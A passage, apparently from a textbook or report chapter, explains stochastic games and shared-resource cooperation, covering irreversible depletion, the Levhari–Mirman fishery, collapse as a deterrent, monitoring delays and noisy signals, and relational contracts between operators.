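On the shared power line, every round offers the same payoffs, because an operator that overdraws today doesn't reduce the line's capacity tomorrow. But if one farm overpumps a shared aquifer this year, both farms start next year with less water, so the breach changes what each can earn afterwards and what each can threaten to do.

Theorists call this kind of game a stochastic game, or a Markov game. In each round the players observe a state, such as the stock of water, and choose actions. The state and the actions determine the players' payoffs and the probability of each possible state in the next round. An ordinary repeated game is the special case with a single state.

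A stock adds a second reason to break an agreement. A player may want to influence the next state as well as raise its current payoff, as Marlats (2015) points out in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*. Punishment can also do more harm when there is a stock, because a farm that answers overpumping with overpumping uses up the water that the agreement was meant to protect.

A Markov strategy in a stochastic game, such as pumping a tenth of the stock each year, depends only on the current state. Trigger strategies and tit-for-tat are not Markov strategies on the shared line, because they depend on who did what earlier.

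### Dutta's folk theorem

Prajit Dutta proved a folk theorem for stochastic games in 1995. It requires three things as δ approaches 1:

- The players can reach the same set of long-run average payoffs from every starting state.
- Each player's minmax payoff is the same from every starting state.
- The game meets the full-dimensionality condition from Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem.

If the players are patient enough, any feasible average payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff are then the payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium. Dutta assumed that players see every past action. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) extended the result to players who see the state and a noisy public signal.

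The first two requirements hold if the game is irreducible. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) call a game irreducible if, for any player and any two states, the other players can act so that the game has some chance of eventually moving from the first state to the second, whatever that player does. No single player can then block the return to a healthy stock. This condition is stricter than the communicating assumption described earlier for a single learner, which only requires that some policy leads from each state to every other.

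In an irreducible game, today's state has little effect on the distant future. A patient player treats a depleted stock as a temporary loss, and threats work in much the same way as in ordinary repeated games.

An absorbing state, which the players can never leave, removes this guarantee. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game can be rewritten as the first round of a stochastic game that then enters an absorbing state. Suppose two farms know their aquifer will be dry next year whatever they do. This year is their last round, so neither can gain later by holding back now, even if both have a δ of 0.999 and no contract between them has an end date.

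### A patch that never grows back

In the commons harvest game, an empty patch never regrows. Once one agent eats a patch's last apples, no other agent can restore it, so the game is not irreducible within an episode.

The two owners of one patch can still both choose restraint. Each can earn 1 unit a step or strip the patch for 50 units, or 25 each if both strip it. With an open-ended horizon, an owner that trusts its neighbour not to strip the patch prefers restraint if δ is at least 0.98, the same threshold as for a lone owner. Neither needs to threaten the other, because whoever strips the patch also loses it.

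But an owner should strip the patch first if it sees even a small chance that its neighbour will strip it. Suppose an owner doesn't discount future harvests and believes that its neighbour will strip the patch with probability ε at each step. Waiting brings (1 − ε)/ε units on average and stripping at once brings 50 − 25ε, so stripping is better once ε exceeds about 2%. On the shared line, an operator that wrongly trusts its neighbour loses some income for one round and can respond in the next.

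Resetting the game after each episode makes this danger easy to miss, because over a whole training run each patch keeps coming back, as it would in an irreducible game. The groups trained by Perolat and colleagues stripped their orchards for hundreds of episodes before the harvest recovered. Without resets, the first orchard they stripped would never have grown back, and they would not have reached the later phase in which the harvest recovered.

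### Reservoirs and aquifers

Reservoirs usually refill, as the ponds behind Grant's two dams do from the Columbia, but a reservoir doesn't automatically meet the definition of irreducibility. An operator that controls the outlet could release each day's inflow and keep the level low forever. According to Hörner and colleagues, it is enough if the game can reach one particular state from every other, whatever the players do. The possibility of a flood larger than the outlet can pass would meet this condition, because such a flood would fill the reservoir whatever the operator did.

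An aquifer can lose storage space as well as water. Sand and gravel layers can refill over years or decades if the farms pump less. But when the water pressure in clay layers falls, the weight of the ground above compacts them, and much of that compaction is permanent. The land sinks, and rain cannot restore the lost space. Farms on such an aquifer would be unwise to deter overpumping by threatening to overpump in return, because carrying out the threat could do permanent damage. A fine or the loss of pumping rights could deter overpumping without using any water.

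Some systems fall between these cases because they can recover, but not easily. *The Economics of Tipping Points* discusses lakes that turn murky and notes that undoing the original change may not bring back the original state. Wagener and de Zeeuw, who model a polluted lake with several users, find that partial cooperation can tip the lake back, but that this is harder to achieve. They conclude that a physically reversible system may be socially irreversible.

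Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analyse a game that shows how this can happen. Each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit, which is b₁ while the resource is productive and a smaller amount, b₂, once it has degraded. If either player defects, the resource is degraded in the next round. If both cooperate, it is productive. The players are learning programs that observe only the state, so the conditions apply to the training discount factor:

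- Cooperating only while the resource is productive is a stable outcome of learning if γ > c/b₁.
- Cooperating in both states is stable if γ > c/(b₁ − b₂).

With c = 1, b₁ = 3 and b₂ = 1, the thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. If b₂ is 2.5 instead, the second threshold rises to 2, which no discount factor can reach. Agents with a high γ could still cooperate while the resource was productive. But after one accidental defection, both would keep defecting and leave the resource degraded, although one round of joint effort would repair it. Geng and colleagues find that exploratory mistakes easily upset this kind of cooperation.

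### The Levhari–Mirman fishery

David Levhari and Leonard Mirman published a model in 1980 that separates the effect of patience from the effect of punishment. Two fleets fish the same waters. If the stock is x and the fleets catch c₁ and c₂, next season's stock is

(x − c₁ − c₂)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

A stock of 1 is the unfished level. With α = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 doubles to 0.5, while a remainder of 0.81 grows by only about 11%, to 0.9. Each fleet's utility in a season is the natural logarithm of its catch, so an extra tonne is worth more to a fleet that catches little.

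Suppose both fleets always catch fixed shares of the stock. Leaving 1% more fish this season raises next season's stock by α%, the following season's by α²%, and so on. Future catches rise by the same percentages. After discounting, the total benefit to each fleet is proportional to

k = αδ + (αδ)² + (αδ)³ + … = αδ/(1 − αδ).

A joint manager therefore splits the stock between catch and remainder in the ratio 1 to k, leaving a share αδ in the water. When α = 0.5 and δ is near 1, k is about 1 and the manager leaves about half the stock.

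If the fleets act separately and use Markov strategies, each takes the other's catch as given. It divides what the other leaves between its own catch and what stays in the water, again in the ratio 1 to k. When k is 1, these two amounts are equal, so each fleet catches a third of the stock and a third stays in the water. With N fleets, k/(N + k) of the stock stays in the water.

| δ (with α = 0.5) | Share left by a joint manager | Two separate fleets | Ten separate fleets |
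|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 29% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 49.5% | 33% | 9% |
| Near 1 | 50% | 33% | 9% |

Two almost perfectly patient fleets leave as many fish as a single owner with a δ of 2/3. Patience makes each fleet value next season's stock more, but its rival will still catch part of whatever it leaves, and both fleets lose as a result. Under joint management, the stock settles at 1/2 and the total catch at 1/4 a season. With two separate fleets, the stock settles at 1/3 and the total catch at 2/9, so the fleets take a larger share of the stock but catch 11% less fish.

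The fleets can sustain the joint plan with a conditional threat. Each takes half of the joint manager's catch until one of them takes more, after which both switch permanently to the Markov catches. With α = 0.5, this threat works at any current stock if δ is at least about 0.55, which requires only moderate patience. If the fleets respond only to the stock and not to each other's conduct, patience alone cannot remove the overuse.

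This model explains overuse but not permanent collapse, because the damage in it is always repairable. If the fleets returned to joint management with a stock of 1/3, the stock would rise to 0.41, 0.45 and 0.48 over the next three seasons. The fleets also never catch the last fish, because a catch of zero in the next season would have a utility of minus infinity.

### Collapse as a deterrent

When overuse can cause a collapse, players may cooperate even with Markov strategies. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) study actors who choose whether to contribute to a public good and risk an environmental collapse if they don't. Their model varies how much the actors care about the future, how severe and how distant the collapse is, and how many actors there are. If the actors care enough about the future, a tragedy, in which defection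 is best whatever others do, can become a coordination problem, in which each actor does best by matching the others. It can also become what the paper calls a comedy, in which cooperation is always best.

Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, analyzes the two-player version. While the environment is healthy, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T = 3 and S = −2. Each year, the environment has a 2% chance of collapsing if both defect and a 1% chance if only one does. After a collapse, each player gets m a year, and the chance of recovery is 1 in 10,000 a year whatever they do. The players are anonymous, so neither can retaliate.

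The table, calculated from Barfuss's formulas, gives the value below which m must fall for each kind of cooperation.

| δ per year | Cooperation is best if the other cooperates | Cooperation is best whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −8.9 | −13.7 |
| 0.98 | −3.0 | −7.9 |
| 0.99 | −1.0 | −5.9 |
| Near 1 | about 1 | −4.0 |

If a collapsed environment gives a payoff of −5 a year, the game is a tragedy for players with a δ below about 0.970, a coordination problem up to about 0.995 and a comedy above that. The operator from the earlier example, with a δ of 0.933, is well within the tragedy range. It would cooperate with a cooperative neighbour only if m were below about −12. Ordinary commercial patience was more than enough for cooperation on the shared line, where a neighbour could respond in the next round, but it is not enough here because the consequences come only after decades.

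The prospect of an early collapse can lead even short-sighted players to cooperate. With a 2% yearly chance of collapse under mutual defection, a player with no concern for the future would cooperate with a cooperator if m were below −197. If the chance were 50%, m would only have to be below −5.

Strong concern for the future is not always enough for cooperation. In the table, if m is above −4, no δ makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other player does. A fast recovery weakens the deterrent further. If the environment recovered in ten years on average, even an almost perfectly patient player would cooperate with a cooperator only if m were below −17.

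A related model makes the effect of recovery time easier to see. Barfuss, Donges and Bethge (2024), in *Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements*, remove all direct effects between the players, who affect each other only through the shared environment. Freshwater extraction is one of the cases given in the accompanying course exercise, *Ex*. Suppose intensive use pays 1 a round, conservation pays 0.5 and a degraded resource pays nothing. One intensive user brings a 6% chance of collapse per round and two bring 12%. The long-run average payoffs are:

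| | Recovery takes 10 rounds on average | Recovery takes 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both conserve | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A player uses intensively, the other conserves | 0.59 | 0.015 |
| Both use intensively | 0.40 | 0.0073 |
| A player conserves, the other uses intensively | 0.29 | 0.0077 |

If the resource recovers quickly, the players face a Prisoner's Dilemma however patient they are, but if it recovers slowly, each player does better by conserving, whatever the other does. Fast recovery helps players who can punish each other, because it limits the lasting damage from a breach, but it also removes much of the natural penalty for overuse.

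This natural penalty deters defection less in larger groups, because each defector in the model adds only its share of the risk. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the finding, *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), more actors require a more severe collapse. Extending the two-player calculation at δ = 0.99 to larger groups shows that each player's payoff in a collapsed environment would have to be below −1 in a group of two, −21 in a group of ten and about −250 in a group of 100 before cooperation could be an equilibrium. In large groups, the critical impact per actor approaches a fixed value that doesn't depend on how productive the public good is. Barfuss and colleagues suggest that their results help explain why polarised beliefs about climate change threaten agreements, since an actor who expects a mild collapse has less reason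 to cooperate.

Geng and colleagues find a similar limit for groups of learning agents. Each group plays a public goods game in which contributions are multiplied by r₁ in a prosperous state and r₂ in a degraded one, then shared equally. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of members who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Cooperation in both states is stable only if the group has fewer than r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) members and γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1. With r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 1.5, the group can have up to five members when γ is 0.5 and up to six when γ is 0.99.

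Foresight can also become less useful as more players use it. *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) models a resource that swings up and down because most players look only at current payoffs. Some players give up a little of their payoff to project the resource's current trend forward. These forecasters do well while they are rare because they change their behaviour before the others. As they become more common, the swings shrink, and the benefit of forecasting no longer exceeds the payoff given up for it. The two types end up coexisting, and both earn more on average than players would if nobody forecast.

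### Stochastic games with a known end

A changing state also alters the results for finite games. Benoit and Krishna's approach to cooperation in these games needs a second one-shot equilibrium that players can use as a threat. Marlats shows with two examples that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient when the state can change.

In the first example, each of three states contains a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation always gives each player 4, and a lone defector gets 5. Mutual defection gives each player 2 in the best state, 1 in the middle state and −2 in the worst. If one player defects alone in the best state, the game moves to the worst state. Mutual defection then moves it to the middle state and keeps it there. Players who have cooperated can both defect in the best state for the last few rounds and get 2 a round, but after a lone defection they would get only 1. This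 difference deters defection earlier in the game, as a second equilibrium would. Cooperation is therefore subgame perfect until near the end, and the average payoff approaches 4 as the game gets longer.

The second example has a bad state, where each player loses at least 5 in every outcome, and a good state. The good state has one equilibrium that gives the players 3 and 2 and another that gives them 4 and 2.5. The better equilibrium sends them back to the bad state, so they can use it only in the last round, when the next state no longer matters. The first player gains only 1 extra unit from using it then, which is too little to deter that player from taking 6 instead of 4 in an earlier round. If the players start in the good state, they therefore get 3 and 2 in every round before the last. Without an end date, patient players could average nearly 4 and 2.5, because the game meets Dutta's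 conditions.

Marlats restores the finite-horizon folk theorem by adding a requirement on the equilibrium payoffs of long games. One set of payoffs must be available from every starting state, and for each player there must be another equilibrium that gives that player less. The threat of the worse equilibrium deters breaches near the end. Because the first set of payoffs is the same from every state, players have no incentive to manipulate the stock beforehand to start the endgame at a more favourable level.

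### Experiments with changing stocks

Laboratory evidence suggests that favourable ecological conditions help groups preserve a shared resource but are not enough. *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability* tests a model in which players preserve a resource indefinitely if it regrows fast enough and deplete it if it regrows more slowly. Before the experiment, the researchers measured how willing each participant was to follow a costly rule. Groups preserved the resource only if regrowth was favourable and enough of their members were rule-followers.

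Fast regrowth favours conservation in this model, whereas fast recovery from a collapse weakened it in the models of Barfuss and colleagues. These results are compatible because players benefit from restraint when regrowth depends on what they leave behind, but lose less from overuse when the resource recovers from collapse regardless of what they do.

*Carbon is forever* reports a climate experiment in which pollution accumulated and kept causing harm in some treatments but had only an immediate effect in another. When pollution persisted, cooperation started high and then declined systematically as it accumulated. This behaviour resembles the fragile strategy in Geng and colleagues' game, in which players cooperate while conditions are good and stop when conditions deteriorate. If operators behaved the same way, they would do less to protect a reservoir or an aquifer as it became depleted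 and needed more protection.

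## Detection delay, noisy meters and the length of the control step

The threats described so far take effect one round after a breach. In practice, an operator can respond only after it notices that its neighbour has overdrawn. If someone reads the meter only once a month, the neighbour may have overdrawn for thousands of control steps by then.

### How long a breach can go unnoticed

Suppose a breach brings an operator g extra units a step for L steps, until its neighbour responds. From then on, the operator earns ℓ units a step less than it would have earned under continued cooperation. (Here g and ℓ are amounts per step, not the ratios used for the laboratory games.) With a discount factor of δ per step, the two sides of the account are

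- gain: g + gδ + … + gδᴸ⁻¹ = g(1 − δᴸ)/(1 − δ);
- loss: ℓδᴸ + ℓδᴸ⁺¹ + … = ℓδᴸ/(1 − δ).

The breach doesn't pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

δᴸ ≥ g/(g + ℓ).

When L is 1, this is the threshold already derived for permanent punishment. On the shared line, overdrawing brings 2 extra units and punishment takes away 2, so g = ℓ and δᴸ must be at least one half.

Suppose each step lasts five minutes. A discount factor of 0.99 per step compounds to just above one half after 68 steps, so the neighbour has to respond within 5 hours and 40 minutes. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the neighbour has about 14 years to respond.

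| Loss per step under punishment | Longest lag at 0.99 per step | Longest lag at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the gain | 238 steps (19.8 hours) | 49 years |
| Equal to the gain | 68 steps (5.7 hours) | 14 years |
| A tenth of the gain | 9 steps (45 minutes) | 2 years |
| A hundredth of the gain | none | 74 days |

A month has about 8,760 five-minute steps. If operators compare their accounts only once a month, a decision-maker with a discount factor of 0.99 per step gives a penalty at the end of the month a weight of about 10⁻³⁸, so no realistic penalty could deter it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the same penalty keeps 99.6% of its weight and would deter a breach even if the gain per step were 245 times the later loss per step.

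The monthly penalty would deter an owner that discounts at 5% a year, but it has no effect on the decision if the owner leaves it to a controller trained with γ = 0.99. The designer could correct this by subtracting the expected penalty from the controller's reward at the step when it overdraws.

A temporary punishment has to last longer if the breach went unnoticed for longer. With g = ℓ, a 5% annual rate and a lag of one month, the neighbour would have to overdraw for a month and about three hours to cancel the gain.

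### What operators can see, and how soon

The detection lag includes the metering interval, the delay before anyone else receives the reading and the time the other operators take to respond. An interval meter also doesn't record changes within each interval, so if an operator overdraws for half an hour and underdraws by the same amount for the next half hour, its hourly reading shows no overdraw.

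The three shared systems differ widely in this respect. On the mid-Columbia, the owners expected to deal with one another for years, and the hourly water accounts let them identify an owner that took too much in much less time than that.

More frequent metering on a feeder doesn't necessarily let neighbours monitor each other. Australia's national electricity market has settled in five-minute intervals since October 2021, but a household's readings go to its retailer and network company. Neighbours may notice a change in their own voltage, but voltage depends on everyone's load. Only the network company can respond to a particular household.

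Wells can have much longer lags. Kansas law requires most holders of water rights to report each calendar year's pumping by 1 March of the next year, so overpumping in January may not appear in a report for 14 months. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the threat of a later loss would still deter a farm unless its gain were more than about 17 times that loss. For a patient farm, the main reason to doubt the threat would be inaccurate reports rather than the delay.

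### Punishment after a false alarm

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled how inaccurate information affects cartels, in which firms cooperate by restricting output to keep prices high. This harms customers, but the firms' incentives resemble those of operators sharing a line. Firms in the model see only the market price, not each other's output. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

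The firms agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm produces its restricted share. If the price falls below it, then for a fixed number of periods each firm produces what it would without an agreement. After that, they all return to restricted output.

In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so when the price falls they can all infer that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because each firm would gain by overproducing if low prices had no consequences. No firm gains by staying out of the war alone, since each is already making its best one-shot response to the others. Green and Porter therefore reject the common view that recurring price wars show a series of failed attempts to form a cartel. Similarly, a period of heavy use in an operator's records does not prove that anyone broke an agreement.

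We can calculate the cost of false alarms on the shared line. Suppose an alarm sounds with probability p after a round of mutual restraint, and with probability q if one operator overdrew. Overdrawing gains 2 units and raises the chance of an alarm by q − p, so the punishment must cost each operator at least 2/(q − p) to deter it. But both operators also suffer that punishment with probability p when neither has overdrawn. Their average payoff is therefore at most

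3 − 2p/(q − p).

With p = 5% and q = 50%, this is 2.78. With p = 10%, it is 2 when q = 30% and 1 when q = 20%, the same as under permanent mutual overdrawing. The discount factor does not appear in the formula. Patience lets the operators use longer punishments, but it doesn't make a given alarm more accurate.

This loss arises because both operators' payoffs fall after an alarm. If the evidence showed who had overdrawn, the offender could compensate its neighbour and the total payoff would not fall.

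### Why shorter steps can hurt

With perfect monitoring, operators that can respond sooner find it easier to cooperate. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay in reporting information. All three are equivalent under perfect monitoring. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still increases the scope for cooperation, but the other two reduce it when the interest rate is already low.

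Suppose two operators can observe only the total flow on their line, which also varies at random. If one overdraws for a whole day, the day's average reading rises by one standard deviation of its random variation. The total effect of overdrawing grows in proportion to the number of hours, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. Overdrawing for a single hour therefore raises that hour's average by only 0.20 standard deviations.

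Each operator chooses whether to hold back or overdraw for one step at a time. If the average reading for a step exceeds a cutoff, both overdraw forever. The table shows the highest average payoff this rule can support with the shared line's payoffs and a discount rate of 5% a year, assuming the noise is normally distributed and independent over time.

| Length of step | Effect of overdrawing, in standard deviations | Highest average payoff |
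|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 30 minutes | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 1 hour | 0.20 | 1.59 |
| 1 day | 1.0 | 2.97 |
| 1 month | 5.5 | 3.00 |
| 15 years | 74 | 1.00 |

A payoff of 1.00 means that cooperation is impossible. With five-minute steps, a low cutoff would trigger so many false alarms that cooperation would bring no benefit, and a high one would almost never catch a breach. With hourly steps, a false alarm ends cooperation after about eight and a half years on average. With daily steps, the average is about 1,600 years. With 15-year steps, the reading is almost perfectly informative, but a single breach lasts longer than the 14-year limit derived earlier.

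In *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz study two firms that sell the same product. They prove that the highest profits the firms can sustain fall to those of the one-shot equilibrium as the time between output decisions approaches zero. The proof assumes that noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and that prices depend only on total output.

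In Sannikov and Skrzypacz's numerical example, the annual interest rate is 10% and random variation in the daily average price is about as large as the price itself. Firms that change output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more than without an agreement, whereas an equal split of the monopoly profit would bring 12.5% more. They also show that collusion can be impossible even when anyone looking at a price chart could tell whether the firms were colluding, because random price variation hides cheating within a single step even though cheating over a long period is obvious.

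For operators with five-minute controls, reviewing the readings only once a day works better if they also fix their limits for the day or do not see the readings until it ends. Otherwise, an operator that sees low readings all morning can overdraw in the afternoon with little risk of an alarm. High readings give both operators a reason to cut back, so each expects its neighbour to help avoid punishment and is more tempted to overdraw in the morning. Because monthly statements delay the readings, they may help patient operators to cooperate, although the same delay removes deterrence for a controller with γ = 0.99.

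Payments between the firms cannot solve the problem either if the signal shows only total output. If one firm has to pay the other after a low price, the firm that pays has a reason to limit its output, but the firm that receives the payment has a reason to overproduce.

The makers of the amino acid lysine ran into this problem when they formed a cartel. Sannikov and Skrzypacz recount that the members first set a target price, but could not tell who was responsible when prices were low. They then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. This gave them individual figures and a longer accounting period.

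Capacity limits can serve the same purpose. Suppose two firms take turns, with one producing at full capacity while the other produces nothing. The active firm cannot overproduce, so only the idle firm can cause excess supply. Sannikov and Skrzypacz show that payments between the firms can then sustain full cooperation, even with very short steps. Operators on a line could take turns similarly if equipment physically limited each one's draw.

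### Alarms and slow changes

Short steps do less harm if information arrives as sudden events. Suppose a protective switch trips once a year on average when both operators show restraint, and four times a year when one overdraws. Overdrawing then makes a trip four times as likely in a given step, whether the step lasts an hour or four seconds. By the formula above, the operators can average 3 − 2/(4 − 1), or about 2.33 units a round.

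But events that signal good behaviour are much less useful. Suppose water spills over a weir four times a year when both operators conserve and once a year when one does not. The operators would have to punish each other when no spill occurred. In a five-minute step, the chance of no spill is 99.996% if both conserve and 99.999% if one does not, so they would punish each other almost constantly. Abreu and colleagues proved that frequent moves destroy cooperation in such cases. According to Sannikov and Skrzypacz, some cooperation can survive if the events signal bad behaviour instead.

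A shorter control step also doesn't make a depleted resource recover sooner. Dutta's folk theorem concerns players so patient that the time before the state changes carries little weight. In a preliminary draft of *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games with Infrequent State Changes*, Peski and Wiseman (2012) instead shorten the steps while holding annual discounting and the yearly chance of a state change fixed. The payoffs players can sustain then usually depend on the starting state, however short the steps become.

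For example, suppose an aquifer takes 20 years to recover on average, with the same chance of recovery each year. A farm that discounts the future at 5% a year gives about half of its total weight to the time before the recovery, whether the pump controller acts every hour or every four seconds.

### When users can see only the stock

Farmers on an aquifer may know how far the water level has fallen without knowing who pumped too much. In *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006) analyse a resource shared by at least three users who face this problem. The users see the stock at the start and end of each period, so they know the total harvest exactly but not how much each of the others took. Harvesting becomes more expensive as the stock falls, and below a certain level it loses money.

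If the stock falls below the agreed level, the users know that someone has cheated but can only punish the whole group. In the next period, they all harvest so much that each makes a loss. They then let the stock recover and return to cooperation. The loss is just large enough to cancel the value of future cooperation, so each user's total payoff from the start of the punishment is zero. A user that harvests a different amount during the punishment gains nothing, because the group would start the punishment again in the next period.

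No equilibrium could punish a cheater more severely, since any user can guarantee itself a payoff of zero by not harvesting. The harsh period is short, so users have less reason to renegotiate it than they would a permanent punishment. But cooperation also requires that one period of cheating bring no more than the cooperative payoff, and that no user can profit by deviating during the punishment.

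The second condition is a problem for very small groups. In the numerical example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment is credible for four users but not for three. Four users can divide the overharvesting so that if one took nothing, the other three would still make the resource unprofitable. In groups larger than four, the main obstacle is that each user gets a smaller share of the cooperative harvest, which makes cheating more tempting. Tarui and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment in which groups of three cooperated more than groups of two, four or five.

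Fast regrowth can also make cooperation harder, because a user can gain more by deviating during the punishment. But when users can see individual harvests, faster regrowth makes cooperation easier.

In the model, the stock has no random changes and users measure it exactly, so they never punish each other by mistake. A dry year or an inaccurate well reading could cause such a mistake. In an aquifer with clay layers, a single mistaken punishment could destroy storage space.

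### Experiments with fast responses

When players can see each other's actions, faster responses greatly increase cooperation. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired subjects anonymously for 60-second Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, and their earnings accumulated continuously. After each game they met a new, randomly chosen partner. Each session had 32 to 36 games and used four sets of payoffs.

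Friedman and Oprea report that in their continuous 60-second games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most cases. When they divided the 60 seconds into eight subperiods, cooperation was less than half as high, and in one-shot games it was close to zero. In follow-up sessions, cooperation rose almost linearly as the subperiods became shorter, and with one-second subperiods it approached the level in the continuous games.

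Cooperation reached these levels even though the games had a known end. With the shared line's payoffs, defecting in only the last of eight subperiods would raise a player's total by about 8%, compared with about 1% for the last of 60. A player that defects earlier gains little if its partner responds within a second. Shorter subperiods also mean more rounds within the minute, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of faster responses from the effect of more rounds.

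In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) tested whether noise reverses this result. In Tilburg, 96 students played in pairs, each acting as a firm that chose to produce three or four units. They saw the price but not each other's output. An extra unit from one firm lowered the expected price by 1, while random variation in the price had a standard deviation of 1.3.

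Players had to keep their output fixed for one, two or three periods, depending on the treatment. After each block the game continued with a probability of 0.90, 0.82 or 0.74 respectively, which kept its expected length at 10 to 11.5 periods. In theory, players could sustain cooperation only with two-period blocks, because with one-period blocks they had too little information before each decision, and with three-period blocks breaking cooperation was too profitable. Each student played seven games, always with a different partner.

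| Output fixed for | Cooperation an equilibrium? | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | no | 24.7% |
| 2 periods | yes | 25.4% |
| 3 periods | no | 20.5% |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant. In the early games, cooperation was highest when players could change output every period, which is consistent with the usual argument for fast responses. With experience, first-period cooperation fell by about five percentage points per game with one-period blocks and slightly less with three-period blocks, but stayed roughly constant with two-period blocks.

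In the last two games, cooperation was highest with two-period blocks, though not significantly higher than with one-period blocks. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that the harm from reacting too quickly to noisy signals is less intuitive than the benefit of punishing a breach sooner, so people need more practice before it affects their behaviour. Seven games may have been too few to show the full effect. Still, the large benefit that Friedman and Oprea found from faster responses disappeared when players could no longer see each other's actions.

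## Multi-year contracts and the replacement of controllers

Operators that can't monitor each other well can leave part of the enforcement to a court or a regulator. A dam owner whose neighbour owes it stored water can prove the debt from meter readings and sue. It would have much more trouble proving that the neighbour could have warned it sooner about a low river. A multi-year contract therefore makes some promises legally enforceable, while others depend on both sides wanting the relationship to continue.

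Economists call a promise self-enforcing if each party would rather keep it than lose the relationship, and they call a set of such promises a relational contract. *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* credits a 1987 model by Bull with distinguishing self-enforcement from external enforcement by courts. Halac (2012) describes relational contracts as complementing the terms that courts enforce and as limited by the value of the relationship.

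### Court penalties and self-enforcing promises

Suppose a breach brings an operator 100 units, and there is an 80% chance that a court will rule against the operator five years later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an award of about 160 units is enough to deter the breach. This deterrent doesn't depend on the future of the relationship, so the penalty works as well in the last year of a contract as in the first. However, the injured party needs proof, the offender must be able to pay, and American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the expected loss.

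Suppose an upstream dam owner can hold back water for a downstream owner's dry weeks. This costs the upstream owner 40 units a year and brings the downstream owner 100, so the joint gain is 60. No court could tell whether the upstream owner had tried hard enough, so the two rely on a relational contract, in which the downstream owner promises a bonus after each good year. The bonus has to be at least 40 to make the effort worthwhile, and the downstream owner has to prefer paying it to keeping the money and losing the upstream owner's cooperation.

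Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, combines the two sides' incentives in one condition. If S is the joint gain per year over what the parties would get without the relationship, they can keep their promises only if

(highest discretionary payment) − (lowest discretionary payment) ≤ S × δ/(1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the value today of all future joint gains, starting next year. The split of those gains doesn't matter, because the parties can adjust it with a fixed annual fee. With S = 60, a bonus of 40 is credible if δ is at least 0.4. For the operator with a δ of 0.933 a year, δ/(1 − δ) is 14, so the owners could credibly promise up to 840 units.

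This limit depends on the fallback. If a regulator's default plan would secure 45 of the 60 units anyway, S falls to 15 and the limit falls to 210. Better external enforcement can therefore weaken promises that it cannot enforce.

The limit also affects which contracts work best. Levin shows that parties can often use the same terms in every period. When effort is hidden, the best contract has only two levels of pay, so the downstream owner might pay the full bonus if spring storage passed a set mark and nothing otherwise. When only the upstream owner knows what holding back water costs in a given year, the best contract may require the same effort every year, even though this gives up some of the possible gain.

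Ray's *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* studies a sequence of agreements in which one party can commit to the current agreement and the other can break it. Every efficient sequence eventually reaches terms that are as favourable as possible to the party that can break the agreement. Delaying the reward gives that party more to lose by breaking an agreement in the early years.

### Expiry dates and renewal

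In the last year of a contract that nobody expects to renew, the future joint gain is zero, so the owners can rely only on terms that a court would enforce. Backward induction can undermine the other promises as early as the first year.

A chance of renewal restores some of the lost value. The table gives the largest credible promise for the two dam owners under a 20-year contract, with a joint gain of 60 a year and a 5% discount rate. In the last column, the same risk of ending is spread evenly over the years, as if the owners decided every year whether to continue.

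| Chance of renewal after 20 years | First year | Last year | Every year, if the risk is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 989 | 667 | 840 |
| 30% | 825 | 253 | 521 |
| 10% | 756 | 78 | 337 |

Cooperation is hardest to sustain in the last year of the contract. Suppose the owners need a promise of 100 and the chance of renewal is 10%. The final-year limit of 78 is too low, so cooperation fails in year 20 and, by backward induction, in every earlier year. If the risk of replacement were spread evenly across the years, the limit would be 337 throughout and the promise would hold.

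Rolling contracts usually include a notice period, which creates a smaller end problem. Once an owner gives five years' notice, both owners know the final date. Courts still enforce the terms for those five years, which helps protect the owners' investments, but the owners no longer have a reason to do each other favours.

Contracts can also put a value on what remains when they end. A hand-back clause requires an operator to return the asset in a stated condition, which serves the same purpose as the terminal value in a reservoir schedule. If two operators share several agreements with different expiry dates, a breach in the last year of one can still lead to the loss of the others.

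### What coal and solar contracts show

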